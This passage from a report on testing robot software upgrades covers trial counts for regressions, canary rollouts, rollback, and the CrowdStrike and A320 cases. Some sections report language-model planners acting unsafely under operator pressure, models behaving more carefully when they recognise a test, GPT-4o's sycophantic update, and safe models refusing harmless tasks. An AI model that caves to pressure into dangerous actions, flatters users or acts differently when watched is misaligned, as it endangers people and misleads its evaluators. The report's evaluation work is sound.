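The 2025 version tests a model with questions about danger but doesn't put it in control of a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models that answer safely also act safely. The benchmark has eleven tasks in which an otherwise harmless instruction is dangerous because of the scene. For example, a person asks the robot to clear away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same information in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a simulated operator pressed it to comply up to three times.

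| Model | Unsafe actions in chat | Unsafe actions when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

These three models, whose weights are public, account for the increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every form of the test, and the two GPT models stayed at or below 10%. In 73% of unsafe episodes across all forms, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted, so testing whether it can recognise danger would not have exposed the problem. A company that chose DeepSeek's model for its planner based on chat tests would have thought it as safe as the GPT models.

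GPT-6 Astra did much better in Alt's tests than in those of Leet and colleagues, even though one of Alt's tasks is adapted from the burner test. The wording, scenes, control software and scoring all differ, and any of these could explain the gap. A company therefore has to test a planner inside its own robot's software rather than rely on a safety score from somebody else's benchmark.

Alt also included harmless versions of each task, such as one with a wooden spoon instead of the knife, and found that the safest models sometimes refused those too. Without such controls, a robot that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, just as the shield kept an arm safe by stopping it from moving.

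When evaluators add tests for new abilities, total scores are no longer comparable between software versions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends either running older versions on the enlarged test set or comparing all versions on a fixed subset of it.

### Good scores and a bad update to GPT-4o

Even a full set of tests can miss a change in manner if none of them measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

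OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the evaluation and trial results were good. One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial users may have liked the update because it was sycophantic.

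The same thing could happen to robots, which now use models of this kind as planners. A home robot's maker might train its planner on customer ratings, and customers would probably give low ratings to a robot that refuses or argues. In Alt's tests, the operator's second attempt at persuasion was "I'm supervising this bench, it's my decision". The models gave way to this sort of pressure about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. A more agreeable planner would presumably give way even more often, while completing more tasks and earning better ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. A robot company could adopt the same rule and treat an experienced tester's unease as a reason to pause.

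### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a robot behaving the same way in a test as at work. A planner built on a language model may not, because such models often recognise when they are being tested and may then act more carefully. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when Alt presented a hazard straight away. Alt therefore gave them one or two ordinary jobs first, as on a normal shift, and wrote the instructions the way a busy colleague would. These changes make a test harder to recognise, but nobody can be sure they are enough, because Alt looks for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete. A company can also compare the candidate's choices in staged tests with its choices on live data in shadow mode, where there are fewer signs of a test. If the planner is clearly more cautious in the staged tests, their results probably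 overstate how safe it will be at work.

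## How many trials it takes to detect a regression

A realistic test can still have too few trials to detect a regression. If a robot packs 19 items out of 20 with the old software and 18 out of 20 with the new, the new software may be worse, or the robot may have had one unlucky grasp. Some regressions show up within a few dozen trials, while others take more trials to detect than any laboratory could run.

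### Comparing two success rates

Suppose the baseline succeeds 95% of the time and the team wants to know whether the candidate has fallen to 90%. The team first chooses how often it will accept being wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the candidate is really as good as the baseline, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call the *power* of the test. The test is one-sided, because it looks only for a fall. The number of trials of each version is then about

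n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates of the baseline and the candidate. The two constants come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and the last term is the squared difference between the versions. Here that gives 6.18 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 340.

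| Candidate's true success rate (baseline 95%) | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 57 |
| 85% | about 108 |
| 90% | about 340 |
| 93% | about 1,740 |
| 94% | about 6,400 |

Because the difference is squared, halving it makes the test up to four times as long. If a trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene, the test in the 90% row takes 23 hours of robot time and the test in the 94% row takes about 430 hours.

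Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials, between 10 and 60 according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). With 20 trials of each version, the chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% is only about 15%. A promotion gate that blocks a candidate only when the test shows a significant fall would therefore let most such regressions through, and the less a company tested, the more easily its upgrades would pass. A better gate would require evidence that the candidate is at most five percentage points worse. If both versions have a true success rate of 95%, about 235 trials of each would give the candidate an 80% chance of passing.

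Each task a robot is tested on adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The standard correction divides the 5% among the tasks, which raises the trials needed per task from 340 to about 730. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of robot agents, names three benchmarks that compare models statistically and notes that none makes such a correction. For a release decision, though, it probably takes fewer trials to keep the 5% rate for each task and run fresh trials of any task that raises an alarm.

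### Injuries too rare to count

If a robot injures people at a rate of r per robot-hour, the chance of n hours without an injury is about e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n clean hours, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ruling out more than one injury per 10,000 robot-hours takes 30,000 clean hours, or 300 days for ten robots that work ten hours a day. (RAND's 275 million miles come from the same calculation.)

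One injury during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Even a robot with a true rate of one injury per 20,000 hours, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without one. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about one per 134,000 hours.

Comparing two versions is harder still. Detecting a rise from one injury per 10,000 hours to two, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, takes about 185,000 robot-hours with each version. By then the old version would have injured about 19 people and the new one about 37, so no company could run this as a test.

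### Matched starting conditions

The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to run them in pairs, with both versions starting from the same arrangement. Only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails give information about which is better, and the number of pairs needed is roughly proportional to how often the versions disagree by luck.

In the 95% and 90% example, unrelated results would disagree on 14% of pairs, and the team would again need about 340 pairs. If matching reduces the disagreements to 7%, about 170 pairs are enough. The minimum is about 120 pairs, reached when the candidate fails in every pair where the baseline fails and in a few others.

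Matching works less well when a robot's behavior varies between runs from the same start. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes AgenticRobotics, a system in which AI agents train, test and promote robot policies. When Yu ran one model twice from the same 100 simulated starts, the result changed for 22 of them. Success rates were around a half, so two unrelated runs would have disagreed on about 50. Matching therefore removed more than half of the disagreements expected by chance.

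Matching also prevents false conclusions. If a team tests the baseline on Monday and the candidate on a brighter Tuesday, the difference in light may determine which version does better. In Yu's calculations, such differences in test conditions raised the rate of wrong promotions to between 12% and 51%, even with statistical tests designed to keep it at 5%.

### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at Toyota Research Institute, is a good example of careful robot testing. The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, fine-tuned them for individual tasks, and compared them with models trained on a single task. For each policy, task and condition, it ran 50 real trials (1,800 in total) and usually 200 simulated ones.

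For each starting arrangement, the evaluator ran every policy in random order without knowing which was which. Between runs, they put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a transparent image of the intended scene. The evaluator also answered yes-or-no questions about the runs, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Blinding matters for upgrades because testers often want the candidate to pass.

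The fine-tuned models did better overall, in simulation and on real robots. But in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, clearly worse than the single-task model. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This freezing disappeared when the team altered the test conditions, so testing only in those conditions would have missed it.

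Fifty trials can reveal a failure this large. But by the formula above, 50 trials of each version are only enough to detect a drop in success rate from 95% to about 79% or lower.

Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with 2.31% of the success verdicts. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails in only 5% of runs, so a few wrong verdicts can hide a real regression or create the appearance of one. Automatic judges may be wrong more often. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that AutoEval's robots use one only after it exceeds 95% accuracy. If a judge mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the 340 trials needed rise to about 630.

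Checkers in simulators make mistakes too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored the same simulated runs with corrected checkers, and verdicts changed on all three benchmarks. They changed in both directions, from failure to success and the reverse, so the overall success rate often moved by less than the share of verdicts that had been wrong.

### Stopping a test early

Checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly as results come in, and stopping as soon as it passes, raises the risk of a false positive because each check is another chance for one. Yu simulated a team that checked after every 100 runs, up to 1,200, and promoted the candidate the first time the test passed. The team promoted candidates with no real advantage 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

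Snyder and colleagues designed a test, STEP, that lets the team check the results after every trial. The team fixes a maximum number of trials and a total error rate, say 5%, beforehand. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the trials and calculates which success counts are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each point in the test.

In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP, an early-stopping test, would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. On two comparisons with gaps of 8 and 9 percentage points, it had reached no decision after 100 trials of each policy, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 would be needed. Overall, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other early-stopping tests. It assumes that trials are independent, that conditions don't change over time,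 and that every result is a pass or a fail.

Their successor method drops the last assumption. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give partial credit, for instance for finishing four steps out of six. To look for a regression, a team would start with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ × (baseline's result − candidate's result)

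where results run from 0 to 1 and ξ sets how strongly each pair counts. The team declares a regression when the score reaches 20. If the candidate is really no worse, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often anybody looks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the baseline succeeds and the candidate fails are enough. The actual method adjusts ξ as results arrive.

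On data from the Toyota study, this method needed 286 real trials instead of 500, and 598 simulated trials instead of 2,000. For cutting an apple, partial credit separated the two policies after 29 trials of each, while pass-or-fail results had not separated them after 50. For installing a bicycle brake rotor, 50 trials were too few with either kind of scoring. Partial credit can also hide serious failures, because a robot that finishes five of six steps and then drops a knife would get a high score.

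Early stopping suits rejection better than approval. If the team stops after 20 trials because a candidate is clearly better at grasping, it has had only 20 chances to see anything else go wrong. A sensible release process would let the team reject a candidate early but require the full number of trials before approving one.

### Checkpoints promoted by luck

Teams save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and picking the one with the best score partly selects for luck.

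AgenticRobotics made this mistake in an early campaign. It began with a simulated policy reported to succeed 55% of the time and tested each new version on 100 runs. The system promoted a version that scored 63%, and no later version beat it. Yu then combined 1,200 runs of the promoted version and found that it succeeded 56.5% of the time. By Yu's calculation, the best of 27 scores from tests of this size is on average 9.8 percentage points too high.

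An inflated score also makes a bad baseline. A later version that really succeeded 60% of the time would look like a regression from 63%, although it would be an improvement over the winner's true rate. Retesting the winner on fresh trials and using only those as its record fixes this.

Yu raised the gain required for promotion from 8 points to 12. In a study that resampled 1,600 simulated runs of eight checkpoints, the stricter rule led to 0.001 wrong promotions per run of the selection process, compared with 0.005 to 0.021 under the original rule. But it also rejected real improvements. The checkpoints it selected succeeded 50% of the time on tasks held back from selection, while the last checkpoint succeeded 60% of the time.

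That comparison puts the gate at a disadvantage because the last checkpoint happened to be the best one. Yu expects the opposite result when a model gets worse late in training. A "wrong promotion" here means promoting a version with no real advantage, which is much less serious than promoting one that hurts someone. All the evidence comes from simulation, so nobody yet knows how often such a gate would promote the wrong software on real robots.

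### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers but biased, and a few real trials can measure the bias. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method based on this idea. Testers simulate many cases, pick some at random, and run those on the real robot as well. The estimate is the simulated average plus the average of the real result minus the simulated result in the paired cases. If the simulated success rate is 80% overall but ten points too high in the paired cases, the estimate is 70%.

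The test of a policy that picks up varied objects used 60 real objects, each from five starting positions, and 700 simulated ones. Adding the simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 18.7 points to 16. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more objects to reach the same precision. For a second policy, the saving was just over 20%.

The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts results case by case. The correlation between paired results was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the researchers tested the second policy only from the starting positions where it did well, the correlation and the saving both fell to about zero. That is discouraging for upgrades, because a robot already in service probably succeeds nearly everywhere, so there are few failures for the simulator to predict. More simulation doesn't help beyond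 a point, because the correction still uses the same 60 real objects.

SureSim also estimates one policy's performance rather than comparing two. A team could apply it to the baseline and the candidate separately, but would need new real trials for each candidate because retraining may change the simulator's bias.

### Near-misses instead of injuries

Near-misses happen more often than injuries, so a team can detect a change in their rate sooner. If a robot arm has 300 near-misses for every injury (an illustrative figure), detecting a doubling of the near-miss rate takes about 620 robot-hours of each version, compared with 185,000 for a doubling of the injury rate.

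It is hard to establish that near-misses and injuries rise together. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. They found that 18 times as many stretches of road had hard braking as had crashes. In both states, stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

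However, the link was about ten times stronger in Virginia than in California. If the study used natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only about 5% more in California. A company that applied the Virginia figure in California would badly misjudge the risk.

The study also compares roads rather than software versions, and an upgrade could change the link between hard braking and crashes. A car that brakes hard sooner may record more hard braking and have fewer crashes, and one that fails to notice pedestrians won't brake for them at all. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-misses as a stand-in for crashes: the two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. For a robot, the distance to the nearest person, measured by a separate sensor, is probably a better stand-in than anything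 that depends on the new software's reactions.

### Negative flips

Everything so far concerns averages, which can hide negative flips, the cases the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each was right on 78.3% of the images, but on 10.4% one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one with the other would therefore break about 5.2% of cases without changing the average. Even replacing a much weaker old design with a strong new one broke 3%.

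Now take 100 test cases for a warehouse arm, each run once with both versions.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 86 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 2 |

The old version passes 90 of 100 cases and the new one passes 94, but the new one fails four cases that the old one passed, a negative flip rate of 4%. If all four involve a hand in the bin, the upgrade should not go out, whatever its overall score.

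But those four failures may be luck, so the team should rerun the four cases, say ten times with each version. It should ignore the original results, because it chose these cases for having failed. If the old version succeeds ten times out of ten in one case and the new version only three, the chance of a result this lopsided from equally good versions is about 1 in 650. The reruns take 80 trials in total, far fewer than it takes to detect a small fall in the average, because the difference within a single case can be large.

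The improvement from 90 to 94 is uncertain. The versions disagreed in 12 cases, and the new version did better in 8 of them. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do better in at least 8 of 12 such cases about 19% of the time.

Engineers can also train the new model to cause fewer negative flips. The method in *Positive-Congruent Training* makes it imitate the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model got right. This cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged. The tests used image classifiers, so the benefit for robot policies is unproven. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an update can also make a model fail on manipulated inputs that the old one withstood.

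### What two weeks of testing can rule out

Five robots running eight hours a day for ten working days can complete 12,000 two-minute trials, or 6,000 of each version. On a single task, this is nearly enough to detect a fall in success rate from 95% to 94%. Spread over 20 tasks, the same total gives each version 300 trials per task, enough to detect a fall from 95% to about 90%. Matching and early stopping improve on this, but a fall of one or two points on each of many tasks will usually go undetected.

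Physical measurements such as speed, braking distance and reaction time need far fewer trials than success rates. If an arm's top speed varies by about 5% from run to run, a handful of runs with each version will reveal a 10% increase. The retrained warehouse arm moved 1.72 times as fast, and the first few runs would have shown this if anyone had measured its speed. Testing can also rule out that a robot has completely lost the ability to handle an important case, as long as the test set includes that case.

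Two weeks of testing can't rule out rare injuries, because the candidate runs for only 200 robot-hours in that time. If nobody gets hurt, the rule of three excludes only rates above one injury per 67 robot-hours. In a fleet of 3,000 robots working ten hours a day, a rate just below that would mean about 450 injuries a day. Any confidence that the candidate is much safer than this has to come from other evidence, such as a verified speed limit, measured stopping distances, or the old version's record, to the extent that it still applies.

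## Whether staged rollout and rollback limit the harm

Two weeks of tests can't rule out rare injuries, so the rest of the evidence has to come from robots at work. A staged rollout at least lets the company limit how many robots get the upgrade at a time.

Staged rollout and rollback limit the harm from some faults much more than from others. How much they help depends mostly on how often the fault causes harm and how soon the company recognises it, and the rollback also has to work.

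### The chance that a stage reveals a fault

Let λ be the number of harmful events per robot-hour, N the number of robots in a stage, and t the hours that each one works. The stage then provides Nt robot-hours. Divide those into m short slices, so that the chance of an event in any one slice is λNt/m. The chance that all m slices pass without an event is (1 − λNt/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−λNt) as the slices get shorter. The chance that the stage reveals the fault is therefore

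1 − exp(−λNt)

Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that work 10 hours a day, and an upgrade causes one harmful event per 20,000 robot-hours (illustrative figures). If every robot gets the upgrade at once, the fleet has 5 events a day. If a canary group of 50 gets it for a week, the group works 3,500 robot-hours, the expected number of events (λNt) is 0.175, and the chance of seeing at least one is 16%. If the next stage is 500 robots for a week, the chance of seeing at least one event in that stage is 83%. The chance of seeing no event in either stage is about 15%.

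| Rate of harmful events | Chance that 50 robots reveal it in a week | Chance that 500 robots reveal it in a week | Events in the full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 robot-hours | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1,000 a day |
| 1 per 1,000 | 97% | almost 100% | 100 a day |
| 1 per 20,000 | 16% | 83% | 5 a day |
| 1 per 200,000 | 2% | 16% | 1 every 2 days |
| 1 per million | 0.3% | 3% | 1 every 10 days |

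So canary groups catch frequent faults but mostly miss rare ones. A stage needs about 60,000 robot-hours to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault in the example, and the group of 50 robots would take about four months to accumulate that many.

Staging helps because companies are slow to react. A company that recognised the fault at the first event and immediately stopped every robot would have one event whether it had released to 50 robots or to 10,000. If it instead needs a week after the first event to trace the cause and withdraw the release, and the whole fleet is on the new version, 35 more events happen in that week, for a total of 36. If it releases in the two stages and doesn't widen the release while engineers investigate, the average total is about 7. Most of that average comes from the 15% of cases in which both stages miss the fault and the whole fleet gets it.

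### Faults that the formula overstates the chance of catching

The formula counts every event, but the company can act only on those it recognises. If it recognises half of them, its chance of catching at least one falls from 16% to 8% in the canary group and from 83% to 58% in the next stage. Waymo noticed the fault in its August 2025 release only after broad deployment.

One event may also be weak evidence that an upgrade is faulty, because the old version has accidents too. Suppose the old version causes one such event per 100,000 robot-hours, a fifth of the faulty upgrade's rate. Then 500 robots on the old version would have at least one event in 30% of weeks, so a company that stopped every release after a single event would often stop an upgrade that was as safe as the old version. Waiting for two events lowers the false-alarm rate to about 5%, but it also lowers the chance of catching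 the faulty upgrade from 83% to 52%.

The formula gives the same result for 50 robots over ten weeks as for 500 robots over one week, because the robot-hours are equal, but for some faults the two tests are very different. If a log file fills a robot's memory after 300 hours of work, no robot will show the problem in its first week, however many receive the release. Other faults appear only in conditions that all the robots share. If a cleaning robot misreads floors in low winter sun, testing a thousand robots in July won't reveal the fault. A canary group in one warehouse will also miss faults that occur only in other buildings.

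### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The most damaging faults aren't always rare. CrowdStrike's security software for business computers consists of a program, called the sensor, and frequently updated files of rules for recognizing attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of those files crashed customers' Windows machines.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. The rule type was defined with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every rule in the tests and the early releases accepted anything in field 21. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. A checking tool had passed the file because it also expected 21 values.

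The crash happened the next time Windows notified the sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs. Even if the average wait was an hour, ten computers running for one hour would have had a better than 99.99% chance of revealing the fault.

CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind (CrowdStrike, 2024). The rule files didn't go through those stages. CrowdStrike classes them as configuration data rather than code, and it needs to send them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. That is a good reason for speed, but sending the files to a small group of machines an hour before the rest would have delayed them only slightly.

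A robot company could easily make the same mistake if it staged new software carefully but sent maps, speed limits and lists of forbidden zones to every robot at once. Staging the program also doesn't test it with settings sent later. The sensor had been in service for five months when a new rule triggered its fault.

CrowdStrike has since added staged deployment for the rule files. A new file goes to a canary group and then to successively wider rings of customers, and the company waits after each step to collect data. After the July crash, it took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of sensors to come back online. The sensor loads early as Windows starts, so a machine that keeps crashing may never run long enough to download a repair.

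### A gate and a rollback rule, tested on bad upgrades

Qin and colleagues, whose shield stopped a robot arm from working, also measured what a promotion gate and a rollback rule catch. They had a simulated two-armed robot learn to put a peg in a hole over 13 rounds of training, and repeated this with four random seeds. In three rounds of each run, they spoiled the new version by adding random noise to its weights, which gave 12 bad upgrades in all. They compared three ways of handling new versions:

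- With the gate, the new version and the current one each did 30 fresh trials. The new one went into service only if its average reward, a score that includes partial progress, was no more than 10% lower.
- With the rollback rule, every new version went into service. The system restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.
- With neither, every new version went into service and stayed there until the next.

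The gate stopped all 12 spoiled upgrades. This was nearly guaranteed, because Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the damage would be well above the gate's limit. In separate measurements, the spoiled versions lost between 16% and 36% of their reward. The gate's results on unspoiled candidates are more informative. It refused an average of 22.5% of them, with rates of zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse.

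Without the gate or the rollback rule, the bad upgrades cut reward by an average of 14.5%. The rollback rule caught 9 of the 12 bad upgrades and never reversed an unspoiled version. It missed all three bad upgrades in one run, so a company that saw only that run would have concluded that the rule never worked. Reward in that run fell by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all within the 15% drop that the rule tolerated.

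Rollback also didn't prevent the first drop, because it happens only after a bad version is in service. Nor did it shorten the recovery in this experiment. Performance returned to normal after about 0.9 rounds with or without the rule, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. A company that releases a new version every month couldn't count on the next round to do so.

Both rules can also miss a slow decline over many upgrades. Ten upgrades in a row that each cut reward by 7% would pass both rules but together cut it by about half. The FDA guards against this kind of decline by having makers compare each candidate with the original device.

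The experiment covered only one task, in simulation. The 12 bad upgrades came from four runs, and results within a run tend to be alike, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent cases would be. The experiment still supports putting a gate in front of a rollback rule, because the gate can stop a bad version before anyone works beside a robot running it.

### Why machines are hard to roll back

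Rolling a robot back to an earlier software version cannot undo injuries, and it is also awkward to do. The robot may be halfway through a job, so the company has to get it to put down its load and park before changing the software.

The old version may also misread files that the new one has written. If an upgrade saved the gripper's calibration in different units, for example, the old software might make the gripper squeeze too hard. If technicians replaced a worn camera with a newer model after the upgrade, the old version may have no driver for it. Qin and colleagues point out that a learned policy can also get worse without changing, because its surroundings may have changed since training. Their own rollback restored the old weights but left unchanged each module's record of its best score, which could still refer to the withdrawn version.

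Firmware is often the hardest part to reverse. In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, an operator posting as hadiaali describes a small fleet of mobile robots whose high-level software updates over the network and rolls back if it malfunctions. To change the firmware on the small processors that handle motor control and safety, however, somebody has to plug a cable into each robot, which takes a full day for thirty robots. At that pace, one technician would need about 333 working days to reverse a firmware release on 10,000 robots, but less than two for a canary group of 50. Faster rollback is therefore enough reason to release firmware to a small group first.

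Others in the discussion suggest keeping two copies of the firmware on the chip. The robot starts the new copy once as a trial, and the old one remains the default until the new one passes its checks. This protects the robot from firmware that won't start, but not from firmware that starts normally and brakes late, unless the checks cover braking. Several contributors also advise releasing firmware and high-level software as one tested pair, so a rollback has to reverse both.

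### The A320 reversal

The largest recent rollback of software that moves a heavy machine was on airliners. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, says the drop lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another.

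Airbus (2025) said on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. It suspected L104, a version of the software on the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The same day, airlines received an alert, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), with an order to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. The alert limits the problem to L104 on one type of computer. Earlier software on that computer and all software on another type were unaffected.

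About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Three days later, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour, or $255, for each aircraft. Reuters reports that on many aircraft, technicians loaded the old version by cable from a device carried into the cockpit, as a precaution against cyberattacks. On others they had to swap both computers. Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft* reports that All Nippon Airways cancelled 65 flights in one day, and that a technician and a component had to travel to Istanbul for the plane carrying Pope Leo XIV.

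This is about as well as a physical rollback can go. Airlines already have mechanics wherever their aircraft stop, and an aircraft on the ground is safe while it waits. The old version also had a service record, and each aircraft could still run it. The work would take about 18,000 technician-hours for 6,000 aircraft, and few robot companies could find that many in a weekend. But recognising the problem took far longer than reversing the software. The order came 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and aircraft with L104 carried passengers throughout.

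Airbus also acted without knowing the cause for certain. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* notes that the investigation had reached no firm conclusion when half the world's A320-family fleet had to stop flying. In May 2026, a writer in the newsletter of a British club for safety engineers (SCSC Newsletter, 2026) could still only guess what L104 had got wrong. A company can roll back on suspicion because it needs to know only which version caused the problem, not how the fault works.

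Going back to L103+ meant giving up a safety improvement, though. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under better availability of flight envelope protection, the functions that keep an aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Regulators evidently thought losing this improvement was the smaller risk, since an uncommanded elevator movement could in the worst case overload the aircraft's structure. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, still barred L104 from the affected aircraft in July 2026 but allowed later versions without the problem.

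Deciding whether to roll back is harder if the old version's fault is as serious as the new one's. If an upgrade stops a robot from hitting people's feet but makes it drop boxes, rolling back means the robot will hit people's feet again. It may be better to park the robots, or stop them from carrying boxes, until a third version fixes both faults.

A canary group probably wouldn't have caught the L104 fault. If Airbus is right about the radiation, the fault occurs only when unusual space weather coincides with the wrong software, so a few dozen aircraft might have flown for months without showing it.

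### How fast to widen a release

A company that expands a rollout slowly exposes fewer people to a new fault, but it also leaves the old version's faults in use for longer. Robot makers have published few figures on the right pace, and CrowdStrike's description of its rollout rings does not include their sizes or how long the waiting periods last.

As a starting point, the rule of three implies that after a week without an event on 50 robots, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one event per 1,170 robot-hours. If the true rate is just under that, releasing to the whole fleet would cause about 86 events a day. Releasing to 500 robots would cause about four a day, and releasing to 100 would cause fewer than one. Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon follows the same principle.

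Suppose the company starts with 50 robots and doubles the number each week. The upgrade then reaches all 10,000 robots after eight weeks, compared with two weeks under the earlier plan of 50, then 500, then the whole fleet. After four weeks of doubling, the company has a 93% chance of having seen the example fault, and no more than 400 robots have run the new version. Under the two-week plan, the chance of seeing the fault before full release is 85%. Doubling is safer if the upgrade is faulty, but if the upgrade is sound, most of the fleet gets the benefit more than a month later.

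The comparison of delay with risk also applies to staging. Suppose the upgrade prevents two injuries a month across the fleet, and count each harmful event as one injury. The delay from the two-week plan then leads to about 0.9 injuries that an immediate full release would have prevented. If the upgrade has the example fault and the company needs a week to react, the plan avoids about 29 injuries. Staging therefore reduces expected injuries if the chance of such a fault is above about 3%.

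An urgent security fix might justify waiting hours between stages instead of weeks. Stages that short would still catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, but they would miss almost every fault that occurs once in 20,000 robot-hours, so the company would be relying on its earlier tests to catch those.

### Who goes first

Staged rollout adds no risk for the people who work beside the first robots to get the upgrade, compared with a release to the whole fleet, though choosing them can seem unfair. In the example, each canary robot has a 0.35% chance of causing a harmful event during its week with a faulty upgrade. Every robot would have about the same chance if the company released to everyone and took a week to react. Staged rollout makes the people near the other robots safer, because many faults never reach those robots.

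A staged rollout becomes unfair when the same people always go first. A permanent canary site would run every release for its first week, and other sites would get only the versions that passed. If the company picked a different 50 robots each time, each robot would go first about once in 200 releases. But a permanent site has safety advantages. Its staff know how the robots normally behave, and the company can install extra cameras there and compare each release with a long record of earlier ones. A company could keep such a site and compensate it, for example with lower fees, though the money should also reach the people who work near the robots.

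Releasing an upgrade to the maker's own staff first, as CrowdStrike does with its sensor, puts the first risk on the company that profits from it. Employees are also more likely to report a small oddity. However, a robot company's offices contain few toddlers, wheelchair users or people who have never seen a robot. Volunteers help only partly, since people who sign up for early releases probably tolerate more strange behaviour than others. Later stages therefore have to include ordinary homes and workplaces before the release reaches everyone, and the most vulnerable people should join only once the earlier results are good.

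CrowdStrike's customers can also choose to run an older version, and a hospital that buys robots might reasonably want the same right. The hospital would benefit when other customers found faults first. But the delay would protect no one if every customer waited, because nobody would be running the new version to find its faults.

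## A testing regime worked through from change record to full fleet

Suppose a company has 10,000 home robots, each with a wheeled base and one arm, that tidy rooms and load dishwashers for about two hours a day. The robots still run the software they launched with. The company now has a new manipulation model for them, the first since launch, which should make them drop fewer dishes.

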